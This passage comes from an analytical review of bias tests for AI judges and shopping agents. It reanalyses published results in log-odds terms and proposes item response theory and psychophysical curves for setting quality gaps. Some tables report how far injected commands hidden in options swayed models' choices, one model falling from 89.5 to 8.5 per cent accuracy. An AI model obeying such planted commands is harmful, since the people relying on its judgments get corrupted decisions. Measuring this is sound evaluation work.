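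Most of this contrast would appear even if the command shifted the log-odds equally in both cases. The fall from 85.0 to 61.5 per cent is a bias shift of about 1.27 in log-odds. Subtracting 1.27 from the log-odds of 99.0 per cent (4.60) leaves 3.33, or 96.5 per cent, so the additive model predicts a fall of only 2.5 points at the wider gap. The observed falls were 23.5 points and zero, and the ceiling accounts for 21 points of that difference.

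The table repeats the calculation for every cue that cost GPT-4o more than five points at the narrower gap:

| Cue | Lead of one | Shift | Lead of two, no cue | Predicted with cue | Observed with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected command | 85.0 → 61.5 | 1.27 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 |
| Irrelevant remark | 85.0 → 71.5 | 0.81 | 98.5 | 96.7 | 98.5 |
| Endorsement | 85.0 → 73.5 | 0.71 | 98.5 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
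| Prestigious background | 85.0 → 78.0 | 0.47 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 98.0 |
| Padding | 85.0 → 78.5 | 0.44 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 98.5 |

The predictions are all close, but four of the five are too low. Together, the five cues should have produced about 29 errors in 1,000 choices at the wider gap. GPT-4o made 14, the same number as without any cue.

With injected commands at the wider gap, the robustness rate was 100 per cent, so GPT-4o chose the same applicant from all 200 lists in both runs, including the two lists it got wrong. If it had a 1 per cent risk of error on every list, it would almost never get the same two wrong in both runs. More likely, it disagreed with the label on those two lists and was close to certain about the rest. Its margin on the rest would then be well above 4.60, and a shift of 1.27 would not change its choices. So the absence of the expected errors is no reason to think that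 the command shifted the margin less at the wider gap.

The comparison counts against two rival explanations. One is that GPT-4o followed the command in a fixed share of choices, regardless of quality. That share would have to be about 28 per cent to explain the fall in accuracy at the narrower gap, but accuracy at the wider gap would then have dropped to about 72 per cent. The other is that the command only broke ties. Breaking ties can at most double the error rate, and the command multiplied it by 2.6 at the narrower gap. The irrelevant remark multiplied errors by only 1.9, so it may only have broken ties, as may the endorsement.

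These findings come from one model and two quality gaps. Detecting a fall from 99.0 to 96.5 per cent would normally take about 560 choices with the cue and 560 without, but Tang and colleagues had 200 lists. They averaged three runs, but repeating the same lists adds much less information than using new ones. Their score also counts a missing degree and missing experience equally, but GPT-4o may not. Because Claude wrote the descriptions of the weaker applicants, GPT-4o may have recognised the best applicant partly by the writing style.

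GPT-4o's accuracy without a cue is 85.0 per cent here but 82.0 in the main results, although its accuracy after the injected command is 61.5 in both. This matters little, since starting from 82.0 changes the prediction for the wider gap only from 96.5 to 97.2. Tang and colleagues also say they chose the applicant who received the cue at random from the weaker options, but that applicant already accounted for 13 of the 15 points of error before the cue was added. If the four weaker applicants had been equally weak, the figure should have been about 4. The lists probably contained one serious rival, and the cue was given to that applicant. A cue on a typical weaker applicant might have lowered accuracy less.

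### Does reasoning protect a model?

Another of Tang and colleagues' comparisons also looks different in log-odds. They tested Qwen2.5-14B against a model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to reason step by step. They report that the reasoning model was generally more accurate, with and without cues, and that reasoning helps filter out explicit noise.

| Cue | Qwen2.5-14B | Shift | Reasoning model | Shift |
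|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected command, products | 89.5 → 8.5 | 4.5 | 91.0 → 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Prestigious link, papers | 78.0 → 51.0 | 1.2 | 77.0 → 56.0 | 1.0 |
| Popularity, products | 82.5 → 66.5 | 0.9 | 87.5 → 66.5 | 1.3 |
| Irrelevant remark, applicants | 56.0 → 46.7 | 0.4 | 73.3 → 60.0 | 0.6 |
| Endorsement, applicants | 71.3 → 68.0 | 0.2 | 81.3 → 68.7 | 0.7 |

The reasoning model clearly resisted injected commands on products better. Both models started at about 90 per cent, and the command moved the reasoning model little more than half as far. The reasoning model was also better at recognising the best applicant, but there is no sign here that it was better at ignoring the irrelevant remark. Tang and colleagues cite its 60 per cent against Qwen's 46.7 as evidence of better filtering, although it started 17 points higher and lost more in both points and log-odds. The differences between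 the smaller shifts may be due to chance, since these tests had at most 200 items.

### Removing the differences between products

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead removed the attributes on which the options differ. Its software, ABxLab, sits between an AI agent and a website and edits the pages before the agent sees them. The agent gets two product pages from a simulated online shop and is told to add the best product to the cart. It can scroll, switch between the pages and take notes, and has at most ten actions.

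Under one product's title, ABxLab may insert a short cue, which the researchers call a nudge. There are ten of these, such as a recommendation from experts, a claim that the product is a best-seller, and an offer of a free second item (which, unlike most of the others, would be worth something if it were true). Two are negative, and count as a nudge towards the other product. Cherep and colleagues tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials, using three sets of choices:

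- Unmatched pairs have customer ratings within 10 percentage points of each other and prices within 50 per cent.
- Rating-matched pairs have identical ratings, but their prices may still differ by up to 50 per cent.
- Fully matched pairs are the rating-matched pairs again, with the displayed prices made equal.

ABxLab doesn't designate a best product, so it has no accuracy score. It measures how far a nudge moves choices, in percentage points. An effect of 20 means that the agent chooses the nudged product about 60 per cent of the time and the other product about 40 per cent. For order, a positive effect means that the agent favours the product it saw first.

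| Model | Nudge: unmatched | Nudge: rating-matched | Nudge: fully matched | Order: unmatched | Order: rating-matched | Order: fully matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 | 16.7 | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 | 13.4 | −1.2 | −4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 36.8 | 55.8 | −2.0 | −10.5 | −47.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 | −9.2 | −38.3 | −23.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 23.9 | 44.4 | 41.5 | −2.0 | −19.4 | −34.9 |
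| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.7 | −8.0 | −5.7 | −35.4 | −53.6 | −42.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 88.8 | 92.0 | 92.7 |

Nudges had a larger effect in fully matched pairs than in unmatched ones for 15 of the 17 models. For GPT-5, the effect rose from 13.4 points in unmatched pairs to 21.7 in pairs matched on rating, and to 53.3 when prices were matched too. The first increase is hard to interpret because the rating-matched pairs were different products from the unmatched ones, sometimes in different categories. The second is much easier to interpret because the pairs stayed the same and only the displayed prices changed.

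A nudge of constant strength would produce almost exactly that increase. In fully matched pairs, GPT-5 chose the nudged product about 77 per cent of the time, which is a bias shift of 1.19. In rating-matched pairs, its choices imply a margin of about 2.3 in favour of the cheaper product. If the nudge is on the cheaper product half the time and on the more expensive one otherwise, the additive model gives a nudge effect of s(2.3 + 1.19) − s(2.3 − 1.19), or about 22 points. For o3, the same calculation gives 14 points, where Cherep and colleagues measured 18.7. The close match for GPT-5 is partly luck, since the pairs and the nudges vary a good deal. But the nudges need not have become more persuasive when the prices matched, because they had less to outweigh.

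The exceptions mostly fit this account. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the product it saw first about 96 per cent of the time, so ratings, prices and nudges could have almost no effect on its choices. Claude 3.5 Haiku strongly preferred the second product and, if anything, avoided nudged ones. The effect on GPT-4.1 Mini fell slightly, from 44.4 to 41.5 points, when the prices became equal. This model had shown no significant preference for cheaper products, so making the prices equal removed nothing that had been influencing its choices.

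Order effects were less regular. Gemini 2.5 Pro's grew from 2.0 points to 10.5 and then 47.4, always in favour of the second product, while GPT-5's was larger in the unmatched pairs than in either matched set. Cherep and colleagues randomised the order within pairs instead of showing every pair both ways. With only 50 pairs, the products shown second may have been more attractive by chance. This could explain some of the smaller effects, but is unlikely to explain one of 47 points.

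### Do agents look at one attribute at a time?

Cherep and colleagues explain the growing effects differently. They suggest that agents decide by rating first, then by price if ratings are equal, and by nudges only if both are equal. As evidence, they note that prices mattered far more once ratings matched. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product rose from 30.2 to 93.2 points. Telling an agent what its user cared about also had a nearly all-or-nothing effect. When told that the user valued expert recommendations, agents followed the expert nudge almost every time and largely ignored price and rating.

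A strict hierarchy can't be right for most of these models. If it were, nudges would have almost no effect when ratings or prices differ, yet they shifted Claude Sonnet 4's choices by 37.2 points in the unmatched pairs. The additive model also predicts that price will matter more once ratings match, for the same reason that nudges do. The agents' written reasoning doesn't settle the question. Cherep and colleagues had GPT-4o read it and found the supposed order of ratings, price and nudges hard to see, and they caution that this reasoning may not reflect how a model decides.

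Their better evidence comes from a separate test on six models, in which they varied the gap between the products. Even a 100 per cent difference in price had only a modest effect, and once one product was clearly cheaper, lowering its price further made little difference. The agents seemed to register which product was cheaper but give little weight to how much cheaper it was. Dong and colleagues found much the same when they asked models about the usefulness of tools.

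If that is generally true, how an evaluator narrows a gap matters a great deal. Reducing a price difference from 40 to 10 per cent might barely change the latent margin, while removing the last 10 per cent could change it a lot. The effects of several attributes could still add up, as the GPT-5 calculation suggests, with each attribute giving a roughly fixed advantage to whichever product is ahead on it. This would also explain why a second missed requirement made such a difference in BiasRecBench, which varied how many requirements the weaker applicants missed but not how badly they missed them.

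### Are agents more easily swayed than people?

Cherep and colleagues also gave the choices to 30 people, who made 50 decisions each. Nudges shifted their choices by 9.9 points, price by 9.4 and ratings by 5.0, but only the nudge effect was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension, often by a factor of three to ten.

This is too strong for nudges. People saw only the unmatched pairs, and on those they responded slightly more (9.9 points) than o3 (7.7), o4 Mini (8.5) and GPT-5 Mini (8.8). Their result can't be compared with GPT-5's 53.3 points, which came from fully matched products, because nobody knows how people would have chosen between those.

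The models' modest nudge effects on unmatched pairs may just reflect how strongly they followed ratings. Being the higher-rated product raised an option's chance of being chosen by o3 by 77.6 points, which left little room for a nudge to change the choice. People hardly responded to ratings or price, so a nudge had less to overcome, yet it moved them by only 9.9 points. This suggests that nudges influence people less than they influence the models, but the participants may also have been judging by photographs and descriptions or clicking through carelessly, either of which would shrink all the measured effects.

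### Do newer models show the same pattern?

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reran nine of Ye and colleagues' bias tests in October 2026. The judges included five language models from 2026, among them GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and two from the original study. The paper counted only verdict changes beyond those that occur when the same question is repeated. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 in 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for any of the 2026 models. Other cues affect the newer models at least as much as the older ones. An invented citation on the better answer changed between 26 and 35 in 100 verdicts in the 2026 models, compared with 7 and 14 in the older ones, because the newer judges mark such answers down.

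Lukassen and colleagues did not vary the quality gap, but they tested another group of models that allows a similar comparison. Typed decision models are mostly language models that developers have adapted to return a probability for each permitted answer instead of text, so an evaluator can see how close each choice was. For most cues, 30 per cent of the verdicts that these models gave with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3 per cent of those above 0.9. This is what would happen if a cue shifted the log-odds by roughly the same amount however close the choice was. A shift of 0.41 is enough to reverse any verdict in the first group, whereas reversing one in the second takes at least 2.2.

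The probabilities also show shifts that a count of flips misses. When the cue was a citation, a claimed majority, a change of position or an emotional tone, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24 per cent of the prompts while its verdict stayed the same. Verdicts flipped about as often.

Emotional tone was an exception to the rule about close choices, because it overturned even confident verdicts. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99 to 42 per cent, a shift of almost 5 in log-odds. The five 2026 language models chose the better answer 55 to 77 percentage points less often when it was rewritten this way. The same tone on the worse answer made almost no difference, because the judges were already rejecting that answer. But both answers in each pair were correct and differed only in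 clarity and coherence, and Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that an emotional rewrite may affect clarity. If it does, the rewrite also narrowed or even reversed the quality gap, and the drops don't measure bias alone.

Position bias may also appear to have declined only because newer judges are better at telling the answers apart. In ABxLab, Gemini 2.5 Pro's order effect was 2 points in the unmatched pairs but 47 in the fully matched ones. Using pairs of equal quality avoids this problem. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) used such pairs for a preliminary check of each bias, but its estimates for 15 judges, which put the frontier models close to neutral, come from a ranking task in which the items differed in quality.

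On summaries of news articles, though, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second option. Its verdicts depended on the order for 908 pairs, and in 794 of them it chose the second summary both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no position bias on the same summaries. An older DeepSeek model, V3.1, flipped on 53 per cent of forced choices in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Claude Haiku 5.5, a successor to Haiku 4.5, changed only 6 per cent of its verdicts in Lukassen and colleagues' position test. That test used answers to a wide range of user questions, so the improvement could come from the newer model or from pairs that were easier to tell apart.

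## How can item response theory calibrate the difficulty of a choice?

Counting how many other AI models can tell two answers apart is one way to measure how easy the choice is. Exam designers take this approach with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimates each question's difficulty and each candidate's ability from a table of right and wrong answers. Here the candidates are AI models, and each question, or item, is a choice with a designated best option.

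In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a respondent of ability θ gets an item of difficulty δ right with probability

P = s(θ − δ)

where s is the logistic function. The log-odds of a correct choice are θ − δ, so this difference is an estimate of the latent margin. The two-parameter model adds the discrimination, a, which sets how steeply the probability rises with ability:

P = s(a(θ − δ))

Both formulas let the probability fall to zero for very weak respondents, but a model that can't tell two options apart will still pick the right one half the time. A third parameter, the floor c, allows for guessing: P = c + (1 − c)s(a(θ − δ)). For an item with a difficulty of 0.5, the three versions give:

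| Ability θ | Rasch | Two-parameter, a = 2 | Rasch with a floor of ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 18.2% | 4.7% | 59.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 81.8% | 95.3% | 90.9% |

The zero point is arbitrary, and analysts often put it at the average ability of the models tested.

### A pair of answers as a test item

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) calibrated about 19,000 choices using the answers of 114 models. Many of the choices came from RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which label one of two answers "better". A model scores 1 for picking that answer and 0 otherwise. Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from items on which the generally stronger models did better. They then held the abilities fixed and fitted each item separately.

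BiasRecBench sets the quality gap by counting criteria before any model judges the options. IRT can also show whether models overlook a missing qualification more often than missing experience. Its drawback is that an item can be difficult for reasons other than how close the options are in quality.

JudgeBench, for example, builds many of its pairs from problems with known answers, so one option is right and the other is wrong. If the error is subtle, weak models will guess and strong ones will nearly always choose correctly. Such an item has high difficulty and a wide quality gap. When two answers are about equally good, strong models do little better than weak ones, so the item has low discrimination. The Rasch model assumes that every item discriminates equally, so it can give both kinds of pair a high difficulty.

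Wrong labels also make items look difficult. In one item about business etiquette in Japan, the answer marked as better states that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. To find such items, Land and Bikel checked whether stronger models were more or less likely to agree with the label. They flagged 874 items, including 32 per cent of the usable items in RM-Bench's hardest chat category. About 81 per cent of the flagged items were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3 per cent of the rest. These figures rely on GPT-5.4's summary of other strong models' opinions.

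A more serious problem for research on bias is that the estimated difficulty can include the effect of the bias itself. RM-Bench sometimes pairs a concise answer, labelled as better, with a detailed one that contains a planted error. If most models in the panel tend to choose detailed answers, they will often choose wrongly and the item will get a high difficulty. An evaluator who takes this as evidence of a small quality gap is mistaking length bias for closeness in quality. Fixing the floor at one half makes this worse, because it doesn't allow for a bias that pulls accuracy below chance. Land and Bikel let the floor vary between items, and fixing it at chance harmed their detection of wrong labels more than any other change they made to the parameters' limits.

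They also had to drop 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer, usually the correct one. IRT can't rank these items by difficulty, so it is least informative about the widest quality gaps.

### Quality as the thing measured

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, turned the framework round. In their graded response model, the piece of work takes the place of the exam candidate and has a latent quality q. The items are four versions of the judge's prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. The probability that the judge gives a score of k or higher is

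P(score ≥ k) = s(a(q − tₖ))

where tₖ is the quality at which the judge is equally likely to score above or below that level. Each version of the prompt has its own a and thresholds, but the quality of the work is the same in all of them. If trivial rewording changes the thresholds, the judge is an unstable measuring instrument.

The first phase of their diagnosis uses two statistics and needs no human ratings. The first is how much the spread of quality within each score varies between prompt versions, which should stay below 10 per cent of the average spread. The second is marginal reliability, the share of variance in the quality estimates that isn't estimation error, which should be at least 0.7. The second phase compares the judge with people, using the distance between their distributions of quality estimates and the difference in quality between the works with the highest and lowest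 scores.

None of the seven judges passed the first phase on every criterion. GPT-4o passed on the relevance, consistency and fluency of news summaries, but its variation on coherence was 29 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash had high reliability on images (0.92 to 0.94), yet its variation between prompts was 100 per cent or more. More detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning often helped, cutting GPT-4o's variation on the naturalness of dialogue from 28 to 1 per cent.

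In the second phase, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring works was nearly always wider for the judges than for people, and up to 4.4 times as wide on image quality. Choi and colleagues interpret this as insensitivity, since it takes a larger difference in quality to move the judge from its bottom score to its top one. But each fit scales quality to a standard deviation of about 1, so a judge that rarely uses the extreme scores would produce the same result.

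The reliability threshold is also open to question. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short answers against ten-point checklists and computed a standard reliability coefficient from 180 sets of verdicts. The coefficient was 0.5223, almost the same as the 0.5231 computed from the correct verdicts, which contain no judging errors. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72 per cent, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

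Zhu therefore objects to Choi and colleagues' claim that a reliability below 0.7 indicates fundamental limitations in the judge. Choi and colleagues' own results contain a likely counterexample. All seven judges had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 when rating whether dialogue replies were understandable. They may all have been bad at this, but if nearly every reply was understandable, there was little variation to measure. Error rates are easier to interpret. For example, Haiku accepted 10.4 per cent of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1 per cent of those that were present.

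Choi and colleagues' method covers scores, not choices between two options, and they leave position, length and self-preference bias to future work.

### Do people and models find the same cases hard?

Many evaluators set the quality gap from human ratings, which assumes that two options that people rate as close in quality are also close for a model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested a related assumption using 1,600 summaries of news articles that eight people had rated from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Seventeen fairly small open-weight models (0.8 to 14 billion parameters) rated the same summaries.

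Cong and colleagues fitted a many-facet Rasch model separately to each group. It breaks the log-odds of giving one score instead of the score just below it into four parts:

log-odds = summary's quality − rater's severity − dimension's severity − threshold for that score

Once fitted, the item response model predicts a score for every rating. The average distance between the actual and predicted scores, called residual hardness, shows where ratings are still erratic after the model accounts for strict raters and poor summaries.

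The two groups agreed moderately about quality, with a rank correlation of 0.371 between their estimates. Their estimates of residual hardness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.089 over 6,400 combinations of summary and dimension. When Cong and colleagues used better raters, comparing the three human experts with the seven models of at least 7 billion parameters, the correlation rose to 0.688 for quality but was still only 0.092 for hardness.

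Some of this weakness may be noise, because an average over three or eight raters is imprecise, but noise doesn't explain the differences between dimensions well. A case counted as hard if it was above its group's median. Consistency was hard for the models in 74.7 per cent of cases and for people in 50.8 per cent, while coherence was hard for the models in 34.8 per cent and for people in 57.3 per cent. Small models seem to have particular trouble with consistency, which requires checking a summary against its source.

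Cong and colleagues caution that residual hardness is not item difficulty, and they studied single ratings instead of pairs. For a bias test, the moderate correlation for quality is probably more important. If both sets of estimates are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.37 means that the two groups would agree on which of two random summaries is better only about 62 per cent of the time. Even at 0.69, they would agree about three-quarters of the time. So a one-point lead in human ratings could be a wide margin for a model on one pair and a negative margin on another. Human ratings can define which option is better, but an evaluator still has to estimate the model's margin from the choices it makes without a cue.

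### A procedure for testing bias

Combining these ideas gives a test that sets the margin in advance:

1. Run many models on the items without cues and in both orders. Estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination, and remove those whose labels look wrong.
2. Estimate the ability of the model under test from one part of the items.
3. From the remaining items, choose some at several levels of difficulty for that model, such as those with predicted accuracies of 60, 75, 90 and 97 per cent.
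4. Run the model on the chosen items without a cue, with the cue on the weaker option, and with the cue on the better one.
5. Estimate the bias shift b from log-odds = m + bx. Here m is the latent margin, and x is 1 when the cue is on the better option, −1 when it is on the weaker one and 0 when there is none. Then estimate b separately at each level of difficulty to see whether it stays constant.

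The third step has to be specific to each judge. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to four benchmarks for judges and found that differences between judges accounted for 84 to 99.8 per cent of the variance in log-odds, while differences between items accounted for the rest. A set of "hard" items may therefore be trivial for a strong judge.

The model's ability also has to stay fixed at its value without cues. Otherwise, if the cue is always on the weaker option, the extra errors can lower the ability estimate instead of showing up as bias. When test designers check whether a question is unfairly hard for one group, they solve the same problem with anchor items, which they assume work equally well for everyone. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses anchors to estimate how far translation shifts the difficulty of each benchmark question.

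Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, carried out much of this procedure for scores. They used social media comments whose hatefulness had already been calibrated from human ratings. Nine models answered ten questions about each comment, then answered the same questions in reverse order. They held the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties fixed, so only the models' severity could change. For the four models with a statistically significant effect, reversing the order reduced the odds of choosing a more hateful rating by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84, or 0.27 to 0.61 in log-odds. These four also scored lowest of the nine on a general index of capability.

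### Choosing the items

Testing a model on items it previously got wrong is a poor substitute for calibration, because those errors can be due to chance. Suppose a judge has a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly on each of 1,000 pairs. It will make about 100 errors on the first run. If an evaluator adds an ineffective cue to those 100 pairs and tries again, the judge will get about 90 right, and the cue will seem to have helped. If the evaluator instead keeps the 900 pairs the judge got right, the judge will get about 90 of them wrong on the second run, and the cue will seem harmful. This is regression to the mean, and an evaluator can detect it by rerunning the selected pairs without the cue.

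Using other models' errors reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026), Cong, Hahn and colleagues split 17 models that grade students' answers into two random halves and estimated the difficulty of every answer from each half. The estimates correlated at about 0.79. If one half's estimate for an answer is two standard deviations above average difficulty, the other half's should therefore be only about 1.6 above. Choosing items with one set of responses and measuring their margins with another solves the problem.

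Adaptive testing reduces the number of questions needed in the second step of the procedure. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, describe ATLAS, a system that updates its estimate of a model's ability after every answer. It then picks the next item at random from the five most informative at that ability, and stops when the estimate is precise enough. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of 5,600 questions about everyday situations, ATLAS needed 41 items on average to estimate ability to within about 0.16 of the full-benchmark result. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar cycle to medical questions.

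An item is most informative about a model's ability when the model is uncertain about it. This means an accuracy of 50 per cent if the model cannot guess the answer, and about 81 per cent if guessing alone gives 50 per cent. A bias test that used only such items would in effect test a single quality gap, so the evaluator could not tell whether a cue shifts judgments by a constant amount or only breaks ties.

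Li and colleagues found that item parameters carried over reasonably well to newer models and to unfamiliar model families, so an item's place on the scale may last for some time. But the item may become too easy to be useful as models improve. If an item has a difficulty of −1, a discrimination of 1 and no guessing, raising a model's ability from 1 to 4 takes its accuracy from 88.1 to 99.3 per cent, where most cues would have no visible effect. Newer models may also have trained on the items. Land and Bikel found one reward model (a model trained to score answers) that agreed with 78 per cent of the labels they had flagged as wrong, compared with 38 per cent for its peers. It may have seen the benchmark's data, in which case its real margins on those items would be much wider than the calibration predicts. Land and Bikel recommend repeating the analysis as stronger models appear, which can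 also expose wrong labels that weaker models could not.

### Too few models, and too alike

Exam boards can calibrate a question on thousands of students, but there are far fewer distinct AI models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that asking one model the same question many times reduces noise without adding a respondent. They get more information from each model by using the probability it gives to the correct answer instead of only whether its answer was right. In their simulations, adding models with known probabilities improved the calibration more efficiently than adding models with only right-or-wrong results. Many developers don't release these probabilities, and they may not be available at all for models that reason before answering.

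Smaller panels flag label errors less accurately. When Land and Bikel cut their panel from 114 models to 29, the share of real errors among the 100 most suspicious labels fell from 98 to 90 per cent. With seven models, it was 71 per cent. Even 114 models provide less information than 114 independent ones would, because many share training data and methods. The same is true of the 174 reward models in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, which come from a small number of related training recipes.

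IRT also assumes that a single ability explains why models succeed on some items and fail on others. As *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) puts it informally, results on two items should vary together only because stronger respondents do better on both. Bias breaks this assumption, because if the better answer is shorter in two pairs, a judge that favours length will tend to get both wrong however capable it is. An evaluator can check the assumption by fitting the items once with a single ability and once with separate abilities for different groups of items, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does for pairs of benchmarks. Land and Bikel found that reward models depart modestly from the assumption, doing better on preference choices and worse on factual questions than their overall ability predicted.

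The calibration becomes circular when AI judges also decide which option is better. *DualEval* (2026) has a reward model score each answer and converts the score differences into preference strengths. If that reward model is biased towards longer answers, the measured quality gap includes that bias, and a judge with the same bias will appear accurate.

*GIM* (2026) suggests that the choice of judge may not matter much. Five judges separately scored the same models' work, and the item difficulties calculated from their scores had an average correlation of 0.911. But *CalibratedRubric* (2026) warns that judges share training data and conventions, so they can make the same errors and agree without being accurate. For example, five judges that all favoured longer answers would also agree about which items were hard. Problems with checkable answers avoid this risk because no judge has to decide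 which option is correct.

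## How small a difference in quality can a model detect?

Item response theory infers how hard a choice is from the mistakes that other models make. Psychophysics, the study of how physical quantities relate to perception, starts from a difference of known size. For example, an experimenter makes one circle slightly larger than another and records how often an observer picks the larger one. Repeating this with many size differences gives a curve called a psychometric function, whose position measures bias and whose steepness measures sensitivity. Evaluators can vary the quality gap between two answers in the same way, provided they can set the gap accurately.

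### Position and slope

Let g be option A's lead over option B in quality, which is negative when B is better. With a logistic curve, the probability that the model chooses A is

P(A) = s(a(g − τ))

where s is the logistic function and a is the slope. When g equals τ, the model chooses either option half the time, so τ is the point of subjective equality. For an unbiased model it is zero, and a cue on B with a bias shift of b moves it to b/a.

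The just-noticeable difference (JND) is the distance from that point to the gap at which the model chooses A 75 per cent of the time. The log-odds of 75 per cent are ln 3, so

JND = ln 3 / a ≈ 1.10 / a

Suppose a judge's slope is 1.10 per criterion, which makes its JND one criterion. An endorsement of B worth 1.10 in log-odds then shifts the curve sideways by one criterion but leaves the JND unchanged. Padding in both answers might instead make the relevant points harder to find, which would flatten the curve without favouring either answer. If the slope halved, the JND would double to two criteria.

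| A's lead in criteria | A chosen, no cue | A chosen, B endorsed | A chosen, both padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 10.0% | 3.6% | 25.0% |
| −1 | 25.0% | 10.0% | 36.6% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 50.0% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 90.0% | 83.9% |

When A leads by two criteria, the endorsement of B and the padding each lower accuracy from 90 to 75 per cent, so a test at that gap alone can't distinguish them. When B leads by two, the endorsement raises accuracy from 90 to 96.4 per cent because B is now the better answer, while the padding again lowers it to 75. Putting the endorsement on each answer in turn and averaging the log-odds cancels the sideways shift it causes, but can't restore the slope lost to padding.

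### How many trials does a curve need?

The most direct method is to fix a set of differences in advance and test each one many times. Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017), in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, suggest that an accurate curve of correct answers against difference may need more than 100 trials at each of at least five differences. Researchers who can't run 500 trials often use a staircase, which makes the difference smaller after correct answers and larger after errors. In a common version, two correct answers in a row lower the difference and any error raises it. The staircase settles where the chance of two correct answers in a row is 50 per cent, so the chance of each correct answer is √0.5, or 70.7 per cent. Requiring three in a row raises that to 79.4 per cent.

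Witton and colleagues simulated both rules, stopping each staircase after it had changed direction 20 times. The two-answer rule took 67 trials on average and the three-answer rule took 146, but the two-answer rule overestimated the threshold. When the true threshold was 10, its average estimate was 14.1. The average was 16.8 when the staircases stopped after ten changes of direction, and 10.6 when they stopped after 100. The staircases started at three times the true threshold and moved in small steps, so many probably stopped before reaching it.

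Shorter procedures are better at locating a curve than at measuring its slope. In *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations*, Paire, Hillairet de Boisferon and Paeye (2022) had people judge the size of discs by three methods. A fixed set took 184 trials, a staircase took about 76, and QUEST+, a program that picks the most informative difference to show next, took 64. The methods largely agreed on each person's point of subjective equality (correlations of 0.79 to 0.86). For the JND, QUEST+ and the fixed set agreed fairly well (0.75), but the staircase's correlations with them were only 0.32 and 0.19. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* also found that several adaptive methods estimated thresholds about equally well, but that one designed to estimate slope too was better at slopes. *Random-effects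 psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition* recommends fixed sets when both threshold and slope vary, and reports that even three levels can be enough.

Fixed sets suit AI models well because models don't tire and can answer hundreds of questions in parallel, whereas each step of a staircase depends on the previous answer. Items are usually the scarce resource. A model running without randomness gives the same answer to the same question every time, so 100 informative trials at one gap require 100 different pairs. A staircase may still be worthwhile if pairs are hard to make and the evaluator only wants to know how large a quality lead cancels a cue.

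### From word lists to images

Liang and Acuna (2019), in *Artificial mental phenomena*, proposed psychophysics as a general way to measure bias in AI systems. They worked with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that related words are close together. For an occupation such as electrician, they blended a female and a male word in varying proportions, added the occupation, and had the system label the result as female or male. If f and m are the occupation's similarities to the female and male words, and k is the similarity between those two words, their scoring rule gives even scores when the male share of the blend is

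½ + (f − m) / (2(1 − k))

With f = 0.24, m = 0.30 and k = 0.7, this is 0.4. A blend that is only 40 per cent male is then enough for an even score, which indicates that the system associates the occupation with men. (Liang and Acuna define the JND as the whole distance between the 25 and 75 per cent points, which is twice the figure from the formula above.)

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, measured detection thresholds for models that accept images. They degraded each image in steps (usually 50) and asked the model whether it noticed a difference between the original and each copy. The threshold was the first of three consecutive steps at which the model reported a difference. For changes in contrast, the threshold averaged 3.4 steps for people, 15.0 for GPT-4o and 15.6 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For blur, it was nearly the same for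 GPT-4o (1.25 steps) and people (1.24).

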